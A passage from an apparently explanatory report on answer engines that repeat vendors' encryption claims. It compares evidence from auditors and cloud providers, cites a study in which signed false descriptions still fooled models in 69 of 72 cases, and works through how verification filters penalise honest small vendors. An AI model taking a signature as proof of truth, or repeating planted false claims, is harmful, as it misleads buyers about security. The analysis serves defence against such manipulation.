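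| An auditor | The auditor reached this conclusion about the systems it examined, at that time |
| The cloud provider that stores the backups | Which encryption settings those systems had when the provider checked |

The vendor's signature would make a false claim harder to deny later, but it wouldn't make the claim true. The cloud provider's signature would be much better evidence, because the provider can read the settings directly, but its signature couldn't cover an old copy on a server in the vendor's office.

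Models may also wrongly treat a signature as evidence that a claim is true. When Louck and colleagues attached a valid signature to the descriptions with false sentences, the attack still succeeded in 69 of 72 cases. Half of the 72 replies cited the signature as a reason to believe the false claim.

### The cost to honest small vendors

An answer engine could repeat encryption claims only when an auditor or cloud provider had publicly confirmed them. In the hypothetical market described earlier, 540 vendors made the claim truthfully and 200 made it falsely. Outside confirmation costs money, so suppose only half of the truthful vendors had it, and mistakes or narrow audits gave it to 5% of the untruthful ones. The engine would then repeat 270 true claims and 10 false ones, raising the share of true claims from 73% to 96%.

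The engine would also reject 460 claims, of which 270 (59%) were true. Many of the true claims would probably come from small vendors, which are less able to pay for an audit and less likely to publish one. A buyer could easily take their absence from the answer as a sign of poor security.

Martinez warns that strict filters against promotion may penalize small publishers that describe their products honestly, while lenient ones favor whoever can produce the most content. The survey therefore recommends judging a filter by its false alarms and effects on competition as well as the manipulation it stops. An engine could keep the 460 claims and tell buyers that nobody outside the company has confirmed them. This would be fairer to the 270 honest vendors but would also leave 190 false claims in circulation.
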